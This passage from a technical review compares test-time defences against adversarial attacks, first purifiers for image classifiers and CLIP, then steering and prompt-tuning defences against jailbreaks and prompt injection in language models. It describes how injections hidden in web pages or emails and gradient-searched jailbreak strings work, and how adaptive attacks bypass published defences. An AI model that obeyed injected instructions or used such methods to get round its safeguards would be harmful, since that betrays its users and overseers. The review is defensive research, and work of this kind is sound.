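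The TAPT paper doesn't state which model the attacks targeted, but its definition of an attack includes only CLIP's two encoders and no prompt. Wang and colleagues call this setting white-box because the attacker knows the target model's architecture and parameters, whereas Croce and colleagues use the term for an attacker who also knows the defence. Even if the TAPT experiments did run AutoAttack directly on the adapting model, the score would be no more reassuring, because DENT scored 74.4% the same way.

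For R-TPT, Sheng and colleagues state that they computed the attacks on CLIP before adaptation. The reversal is clearest in their results on a set of flower photographs. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, and FGSM is the single-step fast gradient sign method.

| Attack | Undefended CLIP (%) | R-TPT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.4 | 54.7 |
| CW | 0.8 | 51.6 |
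| FGSM | 4.8 | 49.2 |

The attack that is weakest against CLIP does the most damage to R-TPT, and the one that is strongest against CLIP does the least. On a texture dataset, too, FGSM, a single-step attack, is the weakest against CLIP and the strongest against R-TPT. Croce and colleagues list single-step attacks outperforming multi-step ones as one sign that robustness has been overestimated.

The same paper's results also suggest how much the source of an attack can matter. It reports two sets of results for TeCoA, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on attacked images, with the same encoder and perturbation size (4/255). Averaged over seven datasets, excluding the aircraft images, TeCoA's clean accuracy is 37.3% in both sets, but its accuracy under attack is 14.0% in one and 35.9% in the other. The first attack probably targeted TeCoA itself, and the second plain CLIP. If so, the attack on CLIP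 lowered TeCoA's accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points when transferred to it, while the direct attack cut it by more than half.

The defence in *ATAC* is more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. Across thirteen datasets, it scores about 60% on clean images and 81% on images altered by PGD. On one dataset of places, it scores 16.5% on clean images and 65.6% on altered ones. An attack should make images easier to classify only if it reveals the correct label. PGD uses that label to compute changes that push the image's vector away from it, so a defence that detects the direction of the push can infer the label. *ATAC* attributes part of its success to a flaw in this kind of attack, but reports that its defence still outperforms the others when the attack limits or removes the flaw.

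### What real attackers know

Sheng and colleagues argue that their choice of attack is the more realistic one because attackers rely on open-source models and don't know what algorithm the victim has added. *Beyond False Stability* (2026), which proposes a way to decide when such defences should intervene, also assumes that the attacker has the public CLIP model but doesn't know about the defence.

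This threat is real because training a model like CLIP is expensive, so many services use one of a few public versions, and someone could prepare images against those versions without having a particular service in mind. The attacker doesn't need the service's exact class sentences. Sheng and colleagues computed attacks with six different sentence templates, and all of them still fooled CLIP. Universal triggers for text pose the same kind of threat, because an attacker can find one on a public model and pass it on.

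But the assumption requires both that the attacker has no access to the defence's code and that they can't learn by trial and error. Anyone who can submit images to a service and see the labels can run a label-only attack, which needs no knowledge of the model or the defence. Croce and colleagues used one with 10,000 queries. A service could limit queries or charge for them to make these attacks slower and more expensive, but the published robust accuracies don't measure the effect of such measures.

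The assumption also becomes less safe as a defence becomes more popular. The code for R-TPT is public, as is the code for several of the defences that Croce and colleagues broke. An attacker who suspects that a service uses one of them can test attacks on a copy. If the defence tunes on each input separately, the attacker can build that copy with only the public model, the code and any stored statistics. TAPT's statistics come from ImageNet, which is also public.

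## Changing the input instead

Seven of the nine defences that Croce and colleagues attacked in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* leave the model alone and alter the image before the model classifies it. Researchers call this purification. Given a possibly attacked image $x'$, a typical purifier looks for a small change

$$r = \arg\min_{r} \; M(x' + r) \quad \text{with} \quad \lVert r \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon_v,$$

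and the classifier then labels $x' + r$. Like the matching loss, $M$ can't use the correct label. Three well-known purifiers rely on different signs of an attack: disagreement between views of the image, low confidence, and low probability under a model of natural images. The results for these three are for CIFAR-10, with pixel changes of up to 8/255.

### Restoring agreement between views

An attack on a classifier also disturbs features that the attacker wasn't aiming at. Mao, Chiquier and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks are Reversible with Natural Supervision*, use this side effect. They train a small network on clean images to turn the classifier's features into a vector $z$, so that randomly cropped and recoloured views of one image get similar vectors and views of different images don't. For two views $i$ and $j$ of the same image, the loss is

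$$M = -\log \frac{\exp(\cos(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(\cos(z_i, z_k)/\tau)},$$

averaged over such pairs, where the sum over $k$ includes views of other images. Attacked images have a higher loss than clean ones, and the defence takes 40 gradient steps on the pixels to lower it. It can change each pixel by twice the attacker's limit, so the change that exactly cancels the attack is always available.

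On an adversarially trained network, the defence scored 63.83% under the most damaging of five standard attacks, compared with 60.90% for the network alone. Mao and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows about the defence and tries to keep $M$ low while causing an error. Dividing a limited pixel budget between these two goals made the attack weaker in their tests, so they concluded that the attacker does best to ignore the defence.

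But the attacker doesn't need to keep $M$ low. As with the closed-loop controller, the defence can run in full and still produce the wrong label. When Croce and colleagues attacked the complete system with approximate gradients, it scored 58.4%, one point below the 59.4% they measured for the network alone. They used batches of 50 images instead of 512, which may have weakened the defence, although it still scored 63.9% under a transfer attack.

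The published code takes the "other images" from the same batch, where they are also under attack. When Croce and colleagues instead used separate images that the attacker couldn't see, the defence gave no improvement, even under transfer attacks. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the defence restores each image's natural structure. The original paper's measurements also suggest that the defence reverses little of the attack's effect. Among images that ended up in the right class, it reduced the average distance from the clean image's features by only about 10%.

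### Raising confidence in the first guess

Attacks lower a classifier's confidence in the correct label, so Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries*, push the other way. Their defence takes the classifier's first guess $\hat{y}$ and changes the image to make that guess more confident:

$$r = \arg\min_r \; \mathcal{L}(f(x' + r), \hat{y}), \qquad \hat{y} = \arg\max_y f_y(x').$$

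One defence changes the input in two gradient steps. Each step can change a pixel by up to 0.15 of its range, almost five times the attacker's limit. On one adversarially trained network, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 60.53% to 79.21%.

That gain can't be real, because making the classifier more confident in its first guess doesn't change the guess. The defended classifier therefore gives every image the same label as the undefended one, except when a large step overshoots and changes the label, which Croce and colleagues found to be rare. Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge that any image that fools the original classifier also fools the defended one, but they call an attacker who exploits this the least realistic case.

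The measured gain comes from hiding information from the attack. Most attacks make small changes to the image and measure how the loss changes. If the defence raises the top probability to $1 - 10^{-9}$, 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to 1, the loss becomes zero, and small changes to the image no longer have a visible effect on it. An attack that uses only the predicted label avoids this problem, and with 10,000 queries it reduced accuracy to 66.6% both with and without the defence. Even that figure overstates robustness, since adversarial images transferred from the undefended network reduced accuracy to 63.7% in both cases.

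Hiding the scores does help against attackers who rely on them. A 10,000-query attack of that kind reduced accuracy to 4.8% on an ordinary network and to 72.7% on one with the defence. But a service could block the same attack by returning only labels.

The argument about boundaries also applies to prefix tuning. Tuning a prefix on a single input to raise confidence in the model's first guess would leave the label unchanged. Yang and Liu's matching loss avoids this problem because it doesn't use the guess.

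### Denoising with a generative model

The third approach uses a separate network that has learned what natural images look like. Yoon, Hwang and Lee (2021), in *Adversarial Purification with Score-based Generative Models*, train a network $s$ to estimate the score, which is the direction in which an image would become more probable fastest. They add Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to a clean image $x$ to get $\tilde{x}$, and train the network to find the way back by minimising

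$$\mathbb{E}\, \lVert \tilde{x} + \sigma^2 s(\tilde{x}) - x \rVert^2 .$$

(In practice, they weight this loss and combine several noise levels.) At inference, the defence first adds fresh noise $\xi$ and then follows the score:

$$x_0 = x' + \xi, \qquad x_t = x_{t-1} + \alpha_{t-1}\, s(x_{t-1}).$$

The added noise $\xi$ has a standard deviation of 0.25, about eight times the attacker's limit, so it drowns out the attack. It also makes the image resemble the noisy images the network trained on. The defence takes up to ten denoising steps, repeats the process ten times with different noise, and averages the classifier's predictions.

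Yoon and colleagues reported 69.71% accuracy under attack for their purifier with a classifier that scores 0% without it. Their strongest attack treated the purifier as if it returned its input unchanged. Croce and colleagues computed gradients through the denoising steps, averaged them over 200 random runs, and got 33.7%. Lee and Kim (2023) got 33.48% in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*. Both results are less than half the accuracy Yoon and colleagues reported, but unlike the other two purifiers, this one still clearly outperformed the classifier alone.

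#### Diffusion models

Later purifiers use diffusion models, the kind of network behind many image generators. A diffusion model learns to reverse a process that adds noise in many small steps. The purifier runs this process partway on the input, then uses the model to remove the noise. There must be enough noise to disrupt the attack, but not so much that it destroys the image's content. The best-known example is DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022.

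Backpropagating through so many steps takes a lot of memory, so early evaluations used shortcuts. Lee and Kim instead computed gradients through a version of the purifier with fewer denoising steps, then ran the resulting images through the full one. The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. ADP is Yoon and colleagues' method, and GDMP is another diffusion purifier.

| Defence | Attack that treats the purifier as the identity | Attack with direct gradients |
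|---|---|---|
| ADP | 66.91 | 33.48 |
| GDMP | 75.59 | 24.06 |
| DiffPure | 81.45 | 46.84 |

DiffPure's developers had used a better shortcut, which recovers the gradient with a numerical solver, but that still gave 74.38%. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) suggests that the identity is a poor stand-in for a diffusion model because the model makes noticeable structured changes even to clean images, whereas blurring and JPEG compression return nearly the same image.

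Further re-tests have lowered the figures. *ADBM* (2024) computed the full gradient, averaged over many random runs, and measured about 41% robust accuracy for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 with ten denoising steps. *DiffAttack* (2023) found that purifiers worked best with a moderate amount of added noise. Adding only a little left them vulnerable, partly because a short process makes gradients easier to compute, while adding a lot lowered clean accuracy.

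Researchers also disagree about why diffusion purifiers work. The usual explanation is that they remove the attack, but *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) argues that they mostly evade it, because the attacker can't predict the random noise and so can't aim precisely. The paper tests this by giving the attacker the exact random numbers. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites an accuracy of 16.8% in that setting, which suggests that much of the robustness comes from randomness. The figure is not a fair estimate of robustness in use, since a real attacker wouldn't normally have those numbers. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* maps how purifiers respond to small changes and reaches a compatible conclusion, finding that they usually smooth or redirect a perturbation and rarely restore the original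 response.

Attacks outside the usual pixel limit can do even more damage. DiffBreak, a 2025 attack, makes smooth, low-frequency changes that look natural to a denoiser. *TARO* (2026) reports that DiffBreak reduced the accuracy of a version of DiffPure to 0.0% on CIFAR-10. This figure isn't comparable with those at 8/255, because DiffBreak limits how different the image looks instead of how much each pixel changes. *TARO*'s own purifier did substantially better under the same attack.

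*PurSAMERE* (2026) points out that a process following the score can stop wherever the score is zero, including at points that aren't peaks of probability or where the network's estimate is wrong. The paper proposes minimising the expected reconstruction error instead.

### Methods that need no training

Training a diffusion model takes a lot of compute, and several recent defences avoid training altogether. Test-time counterattacks (TTC), which Xing, Zhao and Sebe proposed for CLIP in 2025, use CLIP's own image encoder. They observed that attacked images are "falsely stable", meaning that small random changes move their vectors less than those of clean images. TTC adds a perturbation to the image that pushes its vector away from where the attack left it, but not towards any particular target.

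Fu compares TTC with other defences on nine datasets, using PGD with ten steps at 1/255. Averaging those results gives the following percentages.

| Method | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP alone | 59.6 | 2.4 |
| TeCoA (fine-tuned on attacked images) | 33.9 | 21.1 |
| TTC | 58.6 | 38.7 |
| COLA | 62.0 | 46.2 |

TTC keeps nearly all of CLIP's clean accuracy, while TeCoA loses more than 25 points. But TTC's results vary a lot between datasets, and on satellite images it scores only 12.2% under attack. COLA does better. It corrects the image's vector instead of its pixels, by mapping the vector into the subspace defined by the class sentences. This resembles Yang and Liu's reference subspace but needs no recorded activations. The attack in the comparison is described as one on CLIP's own predictions, so these scores are probably a poor guide to performance against an attacker who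 anticipates the counterattack.

#### Averaging over shifted copies

Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles*, make no attempt to find the right correction. They shift the image by a few pixels in every direction, run each copy through part of the network, shift the activations back into line, and average them:

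$$\hat{\phi}(x) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i\, \phi(g_i(x)).$$

Here $g_i$ is a shift, $A_i$ undoes it in the activations, and $\phi$ is the first part of the network. Shifts of up to three pixels give $7 \times 7 = 49$ copies. The term "stochastic resonance" comes from signal processing, where it means using added noise to recover a weak signal. R-TPT also combines several versions of an image, but it averages predictions rather than activations.

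The idea is that the image's content survives the shifts while the effect of the attack differs from copy to copy and partly cancels. How much it cancels depends on the correlation $\rho$ between these effects. If they are equally large, the average retains a fraction

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + (N-1)\rho}{N}}$$

of their size. With 49 copies and no correlation, that is one seventh. Lao and colleagues measured correlations between 0.09 and 0.41 in the layers of one network under an attack aimed at the defence. At 0.4, the fraction is 64%, and adding more copies would hardly lower it. Cancellation is therefore real but much weaker than the ideal case.

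The results are consistent with that explanation. The table shows an adversarially trained network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255. The aware attacker knows every shift and computes gradients through all the copies.

| Attack | Network alone | With averaging | With averaging, aware attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-100 | 46.37 | 55.17 | 52.39 |
| Worst of four attacks | 45.90 | 53.68 | 50.95 |
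| AutoAttack | 44.11 | 49.78 | not reported |

About five or six points of the gain remain when the attacker knows about the defence, whereas the first two purifiers kept none of theirs. The result is also easier to trust because fixed shifts involve no randomness or inner optimisation, so the attacker can compute the gradient directly. However, it comes from the method's developers, and the figure for the strongest attack is missing. They argue that an attack designed around the defence is impractical because it needs 10.6 GB of memory for one image, but many ordinary graphics cards have that much.

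Averaging also combines well with other defences. For CLIP on ImageNet, adding it to TTC raised accuracy under PGD at 1/255 from 38.49% to 48.10%, and clean accuracy from 49.34% to 54.92%.

### Input changes and prefix changes

These methods differ in what they adjust and in what they need besides the classifier.

| Method | What it adjusts | Extra network |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between views | Pixels | Small network on the classifier's features |
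| Confidence in the first guess | Pixels | None |
| Score-based and diffusion purifiers | Pixels | Separate generative model |
| TTC | Pixels | None |
| Stochastic resonance | Position of the image, then averaged activations | None |
| Test-time prefix tuning | Added prefix | None, but needs stored projection matrices |

In principle, changing the input is more powerful than tuning a prefix. If the purifier can change each pixel as much as the attacker can, one of its possible changes restores the original image exactly. A prefix leaves the altered words in place and can only change how the layers process them. But a purifier has to find the right change without a label, and none of the three early methods came close to finding it.

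A prefix also has the advantage that it can supply vectors no real input would produce, at every layer. And it doesn't overwrite evidence in the input, whereas a purifier can if it adds too much noise. But a generative purifier can work with any classifier for the same kind of image, while Yang and Liu's matrices are specific to one model with one base prefix.

A defence has fewer ways to change text than images. A gradient step on an image produces another image, because pixel values can change by tiny amounts, but a step on a word's vector usually produces a vector that belongs to no word. Rounding to the nearest word will often give back the original, and a step long enough to reach a different word may change the meaning, as when "just" becomes "hardly". The defence could leave the vectors unrounded, since a frozen model accepts any vector, but small changes to existing vectors can't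 delete the three extra words of a universal trigger. Text also has no obvious equivalent of shifting an image by one pixel.

A text purifier could search through word substitutions, as the PWWS attack does, or have a generative model rewrite the sentence. Either could change the sentiment the classifier is supposed to detect. Prefix tuning avoids this problem because it leaves the words unchanged and takes gradient steps on prefix vectors, which don't need to correspond to words.

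## Models that generate text

Yang and Liu's classifier predicts only one token, while a chat model may write hundreds. They leave text generation to future work, and there seems to be no published test of per-batch prefix tuning on a model that writes longer replies. The difficulty is the matching loss, which needs a position at which to measure activations and a record of correct activations there. The prefix itself is not an obstacle, since Li and Liang designed prefix-tuning for generation.

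### Why the matching loss doesn't carry over

A reply of $T$ tokens has $T$ output positions $o_1, \dots, o_T$ instead of one, so the obvious extension of the loss for one prompt is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{j=0}^{N-1} \left\lVert h_{o_t}^{(j)} \left( I - Q_t^{(j)} \right) \right\rVert .$$

It isn't clear what $Q_t^{(j)}$ should be. With a separate subspace for each position, the system would compare the twentieth token of one reply with the twentieth tokens of unrelated replies. A single subspace for all positions would have to cover the activations that come before every kind of word, which would make it so broad that it would leave little to correct.

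The reference also requires correct examples, but free text has no single right answer to check against, because two good summaries of the same article may share few words. If the goal is safety, the right behaviour also depends on the request, since the model should refuse some and answer others. A fluent answer to a dangerous request may have typical activations, which the matching loss would not change. A defence therefore needs labelled examples of good and bad behaviour, or a separate judge.

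Timing is also a problem, because the activations at $o_2$ depend on the first generated token and so aren't available until the model has written it. The system could retune the prefix after every token, but a new prefix changes the activations at all later positions, so the model would have to reprocess the whole text each time instead of reusing its stored keys and values. Alternatively, the system could tune the prefix once on the prompt, but the same correction might not suit the whole reply.

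*SLOT* (2025) shows that tuning once per prompt can work, though it was not designed as a defence. It tunes one small vector so that the model predicts the prompt's own tokens better, then adds that vector to the final activations throughout the reply. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) changes the stored keys and values once, after the model has read the prompt. This avoids a problem with methods that edit activations at every generated token, which can overshoot because the edits compound across layers and tokens. A prefix tuned on the prompt should have the same advantage, since it also acts through keys and values that stay fixed during the reply.

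*Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) comes closer to the matching loss. Its method takes gradient steps at inference to move the model's attention queries towards prototypes of a desired attribute. The developer chooses the attributes, so the prototypes contain the information about right and wrong that Yang and Liu's subspace lacks. The method matched or outperformed fixed steering directions in tests of planning, style and truthfulness, but these tests did not include attacks on the model.

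### Defences learned once

Defences for models that generate text mostly address two attacks. In a jailbreak, a user words a request so that the model gives an answer its developers trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone other than the user hides instructions in a web page, email or other data that the model reads.

In *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) put five trained vectors in front of a frozen model's input. Unlike a prefix, these vectors exist only at the input layer. Training uses ordinary instructions, half of them with an injection added to the data, and adjusts the vectors so that the model responds as it would have without the injection. The vectors stay fixed at inference. The table gives averages, in percent, over four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The last row shows how often a judge preferred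 the model's replies to those of a version of GPT-4.

| Measure | Undefended | With DefensiveTokens |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success, TaskTracker (31,000 handwritten injections) | 27.0 | 0.24 |
| Attack success, InjecAgent (models that call tools) | 26.6 | 5.2 |
| Attack success, GCG | 95.2 | 48.8 |
| Win rate on ordinary instructions | 29.8 | 29.7 |

GCG uses gradients to search for a string of tokens that makes the attack work, much like the search for a universal trigger. Here the attacker knew the five vectors and computed gradients through them, so 48.8% is the result of an adaptive attack. The figure ranges from 24.6% to 73.6% across models. Retraining all the weights with the same loss gives an average of 28.8%.

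The trained vectors are about a hundred times as large as those of real words, so a developer probably couldn't get the same effect by writing a warning in front of the input. The vectors' position also matters. On one Llama model, five vectors at the start of the input left the win rate at 28.5%, while five at the end reduced it to 5.1%.

*CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) also uses a fixed correction, but applies it to activations. The developer computes a direction $d$ that separates cases where the model follows an injected instruction from cases where it resists. At inference, the system subtracts a fixed multiple of $d$ from the activations of all text from tools, then rescales those activations to their original length. It does this only while the model reads its input, so the edits don't accumulate over the reply.

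Russinovich tested five models with 8 to 106 billion parameters on AgentDojo, a benchmark for models that carry out tasks with tools. The defence cut the share of compromised tasks from 10–49% to 0.6–7.9%. The models kept 93% to 100% of their normal performance, although one model's figure drops from 94.4% to 85.2% if the scoring doesn't ignore unusual spaces and dashes. An attacker that kept rewriting its injections against the defended system succeeded 17.5% and 18.8% of the time on two models, compared with 67.3% and 73.0% without the defence.

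The correction works less well when the injection changes a detail of a legitimate action, such as the text of a message the user did ask for. In one search for wordings that get past the defence, 13 of 18 such attacks succeeded. Russinovich found no detectable sign that the model would use the attacker's value until it was writing that value. This suggests that a correction made while the model reads the prompt can come too early, which would also be a problem for a prefix tuned once per prompt. Steering during generation didn't fix the problem either.

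### Steering according to the input

A fixed correction suits prompt injection because the right response is always to ignore instructions in the data. With jailbreaks, a constant push towards refusal also makes the model refuse harmless requests, so *AdaSteer* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) varies the push.

They compute two directions in advance. The rejection direction is the mean activation for harmful requests that the model refused, minus the mean for harmful requests that it answered. The harmfulness direction is the mean for harmless requests that it answered, minus the same mean for answered harmful ones. All these activations come from the last token of the prompt, which takes the place of the classifier's output position. For a new prompt with activation $h$, the system measures how far $h$ lies along each direction $d$ from the mean $\mu$ of the answered harmful requests, and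 computes a steering strength from it:

$$\lambda = w\, (h - \mu) \cdot d + b .$$

The constants $w$ and $b$ are fitted in advance, separately for each direction. The system then adds $\lambda_r v_r + \lambda_c v_c$ to the activations, where $v_r$ pushes towards refusal and $v_c$ towards answering. Only the strengths $\lambda_r$ and $\lambda_c$ depend on the input, and computing them takes no gradient steps.

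Much of the difference in how the defence treats jailbreaks and ordinary requests comes from the second strength, the push towards answering. On Llama 3.1, GCG jailbreaks and ordinary requests receive a similar average push towards refusal (0.08 and 0.09), but the average push towards answering is only 0.01 for the jailbreaks, compared with 0.22 for ordinary requests. Without the push towards answering, the model answers 74.4% of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests, down from 97.8%.

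The next table shows percentages without and with AdaSteer. Attack success is an average over seven kinds of jailbreak. For Llama without steering, the average calculated from the seven separate scores differs from the paper's overall figure, and the table uses the calculated one. The win rate compares the steered model's replies to ordinary requests with the original model's, so 50% means no change in quality.

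| Model | Attack success | Suspicious-sounding harmless requests answered | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.4 → 8.1 | 94.4 → 97.9 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.6 → 8.3 | 95.0 → 91.1 | 48.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.7 → 14.1 | 86.3 → 92.8 | 48.3 |

*Test-Time Safety Alignment* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) reports a less favourable outside test of AdaSteer on Llama 3.1 8B, using an automatic moderation service to flag harmful replies. On 2,000 jailbreaks, AdaSteer reduced the number of flagged replies from 218 to 85. On 400 undisguised harmful requests, the number rose from 17 to 22, a difference small enough to be chance. The service scores the text itself, so it can also flag a refusal that repeats the harmful request.

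Other steering methods have been less successful at preserving performance on ordinary tasks. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) describes earlier work in which stronger steering towards refusal substantially lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The paper's own method chooses which features to steer by comparing the same harmful request with and without the jailbreak wording. It preserved MMLU scores on three of four models.

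### Fixed and input-dependent vectors compared

AdaSteer beat the fixed-strength steering methods in its comparison, but those methods also use different directions, so the gain may not come from adapting the strength. Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Dynamic Deep Prompt Optimization for Defending Against Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs*.

Their defence, DDPO, trains a small network that takes the activation at the last prompt token and outputs one vector. The system inserts that vector as an extra position after the prompt, partway up the model, and reuses it for every token of the reply. Training teaches the network to produce vectors that make the model refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones helpfully. For comparison, Obidov and colleagues trained a single fixed vector on the same data and inserted it at the same layer. The table gives percentages, with attack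 success averaged over nine kinds of harmful prompt.

| Model | Attack success: undefended | Fixed vector | Vector computed per prompt | Harmless requests answered: fixed | Per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 6.8 | 12.3 | 0.8 | 98.6 | 97.8 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 59.5 | 22.9 | 0.4 | 86.8 | 94.6 |
| Vicuna 13B | 35.4 | 47.2 | 0.7 | 96.0 | 95.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 9.6 | 9.5 | 1.4 | 70.0 | 93.2 |
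| OpenChat 7B | 71.2 | 79.3 | 1.0 | 99.0 | 95.6 |

Computing the vector from the prompt gives far better protection on every model, and MMLU scores fall by less than two points. However, the fixed vector is a weak competitor. On three of the five models, attacks succeed more often with it than with no defence at all. (The undefended scores seem to come from a slightly different set of prompts, but that is unlikely to explain gaps of up to 12 points.)

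The network also has far more trainable parameters than the fixed vector, about 4.2 million compared with 4,096 for a model with activations of length 4,096. A fixed prefix placed before the prompt at every layer would be a fairer comparison. The DefensiveTokens results suggest that position alone can make a large difference.

Obidov and colleagues also choose a different layer from Yang and Liu. They insert the vector where harmful and harmless prompts have the least similar activations, which is 62% to 81% of the way up the model rather than near the bottom. Training with labelled examples may explain the difference, because DDPO can use a layer where the two kinds of prompt are far apart, while an unlabelled matching loss doesn't indicate which side is the right one.

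The evidence on whether adapting to the input helps against prompt injection is mixed. Russinovich compared CounterSteer with AGRI, which intervenes only when a detector inside the model signals an injection. On one model, AGRI allowed fewer compromises than CounterSteer (6.2% against 9.1%) but preserved less normal performance (78.0% against 90.6%). On another, AGRI allowed more compromises (10.0% against 7.2%) but preserved all of the normal performance, compared with 94.1% for CounterSteer. Russinovich had to rebuild AGRI from its published description, so the original might perform differently.

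None of these comparisons tests tuning at inference. DDPO's network computes its vector in one pass, without measuring whether the vector works on the given prompt. Measuring what tuning adds would require training a strong fixed prefix and comparing it with the same prefix after a few tuning steps on each prompt.

### Tuning on each prompt

The closest published defence to such tuning is Saglam and Kalogerias's own method, TSA. It adjusts the vectors of the prompt's words instead of adding a prefix, and it scores the reply instead of matching activations. If $X$ contains the word vectors, $f(X)$ is the model's reply and $h$ is the highest of the moderation service's scores for 13 kinds of harm, TSA tries to minimise

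$$\Phi(X) = h(f(X)).$$

This avoids the problems with the matching loss, because the system judges a finished piece of text and needs no record of correct activations. But it can't backpropagate through the moderation service, so it estimates the gradient by trial:

$$g = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\Phi(X + \mu U_i) - \Phi(X)}{\mu}\, U_i .$$

Each $U_i$ is random noise, and $\mu$ sets its size. If adding $0.05\,U_i$ raises the harm score from 0.6 to 0.7, that trial contributes $2U_i$ to the estimate, and the update moves the word vectors in the opposite direction. The process stops when the score falls below 0.1 or after ten updates.

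On the 2,000 jailbreaks, TSA reduced flagged replies to zero for four models, which each had between 17 and 218 without it. For the smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, flagged replies fell from 278 to 59. Each changed vector was still closest to its original word, so the prompt would read the same if converted back into text. A defence for text can therefore use small changes to word vectors without rounding them to real words.

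The zeros are less impressive than they look because TSA uses the same service that counts the harmful replies. A filter that withheld every reply with a harm score above 0.1 would do just as well by this measure. Unlike that filter, TSA still gives the user a reply, but the main results don't measure how helpful the replies are. For 210 harmless prompts written to resemble jailbreaks, the only reported result is that harm scores didn't rise. The experiments generate only 128 tokens per reply, so they don't show whether harmful content could appear later in a longer one. They also don't compare TSA with a prefix learned once for the same objective.

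*Test-Time Immunization* (2025) adapts the model more permanently. When it detects a jailbreak, it stores the prompt with a refusal and fine-tunes the model on the stored examples, along with ordinary questions and answers to prevent excessive refusals. The model is therefore no longer frozen, and poisoning is a risk again. An attacker who could get harmless prompts misclassified as jailbreaks might teach the model to refuse them.

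DefensiveTokens and CounterSteer were tested against attackers who knew about the defence. The papers on AdaSteer, DDPO and TSA report no such attack in their main experiments, so their low figures may hold only for prompts written without the defence in mind. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that stronger adaptive attacks bypassed published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection.

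## What the defence costs

The system tunes an added prefix for every batch, whether or not anyone has altered the inputs. This therefore mostly affects people who submit ordinary text, who wait longer for answers and may find that some are worse.

### Clean accuracy

The table shows clean accuracy on SST-2 in percent. The last row is the earlier estimate from mixed test data, where Yang and Liu used the setting they chose for triggers on all inputs.

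| Base prefix | Without tuning | With tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.48 | 92.59 |
| Augmented with PWWS, 100 epochs | 91.21 | 90.39 |
| Augmented with VIPER, 100 epochs | 93.63 | 92.97 |
| Augmented with SCPN, 100 epochs | 89.13 | 89.24 |
| Adversarially trained, settings chosen for triggers | about 94 | about 87 |

With the ordinary prefix, tuning increases the number of correctly classified reviews by two out of 1,821. With PWWS augmentation, it reduces the number by 15, and in the last row it reduces it by well over a hundred.

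With unsquared lengths in the loss, neither the gradient at the activation nor Adam's first step shrinks along with the residual. The update can be about as large for a clean review with a residual of 0.01 as for an altered one with a residual of 1, so the closeness of clean activations to the reference subspace doesn't explain the first row.

Clean reviews are safer for a different reason. A label changes only if the push carries the top activation across the boundary between two classes, and most clean reviews are probably well away from it, so a small enough push won't change their labels. The size of the push depends on the learning rate and the number of steps, which Yang and Liu tuned on development data, apparently separately for each kind of test data. On clean data, a learning rate close to zero would preserve accuracy because it would barely change the activations. So the 92.59%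 accuracy doesn't show that a setting strong enough to undo a trigger is harmless, and the last row suggests that it isn't.

Tuning is also riskier when the reference subspace fits clean text badly. For the augmented prefixes, the subspace has to cover altered training examples as well as clean ones, and Yang and Liu suggest that the two produce different activations even when the model classifies both correctly. Clean accuracy fell for five of the nine augmented prefixes they tested, rose for three and stayed the same for one. It never fell for prefixes augmented with SCPN, perhaps because SCPN's paraphrases look more like ordinary sentences than text with swapped words or characters does.

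#### Clean accuracy in image-text models

For CLIP, the measured effect on clean accuracy depends on the baseline. Wang and colleagues report that TAME's tuning step raises average clean accuracy by 0.2 to 0.4 points compared with TAME's own prompts before tuning. On the eight datasets that the two papers share, TAME averages 60.0%, while plain CLIP averages 61.4% in the tests by Sheng and colleagues. The papers use different class sentences, so the 1.4-point gap is only a rough guide.

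R-TPT averages 61.1% on those datasets, almost the same as plain CLIP, but accuracy on satellite images falls from 42.2% to 34.7%. Simply averaging the views gives only 28.2% on those images, so the altered views seem to cause the drop and the rest of the method seems to recover part of it. R-TPT also lowers the average clean accuracy of TeCoA, the adversarially fine-tuned CLIP, from 33.4% to 30.9%.

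Other defences for CLIP vary much more in clean accuracy. In a comparison of six on CIFAR-10, *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) reports clean accuracies from 55.10% to 84.49%. The defence with the lowest clean accuracy does better on attacked images, scoring 73.65% when pixels are changed by up to 1/255. *ATAC* attributes its own, smaller loss of clean accuracy to "correcting" some clean examples. Results for the same defence can also conflict. TTC lost one point of clean accuracy in Fu's comparison but 23 points in *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026).

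### Computing time and the break-even point

Yang and Liu timed each stage on NVIDIA 3090 graphics cards. The first five rows below are in GPU-minutes, and the last two are calculated from them.

| | SST-2 | AG's News | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training of the base prefix | 370 | 493 | 1,385 |
| Adversarial training of the base prefix | 1,770 | 5,575 | 16,028 |
| Preparing the reference | 1.0 | 69.9 | 721.5 |
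| Testing without tuning | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Testing with tuning | 1.0 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Extra time per test input | 23 ms | 42 ms | 35 ms |
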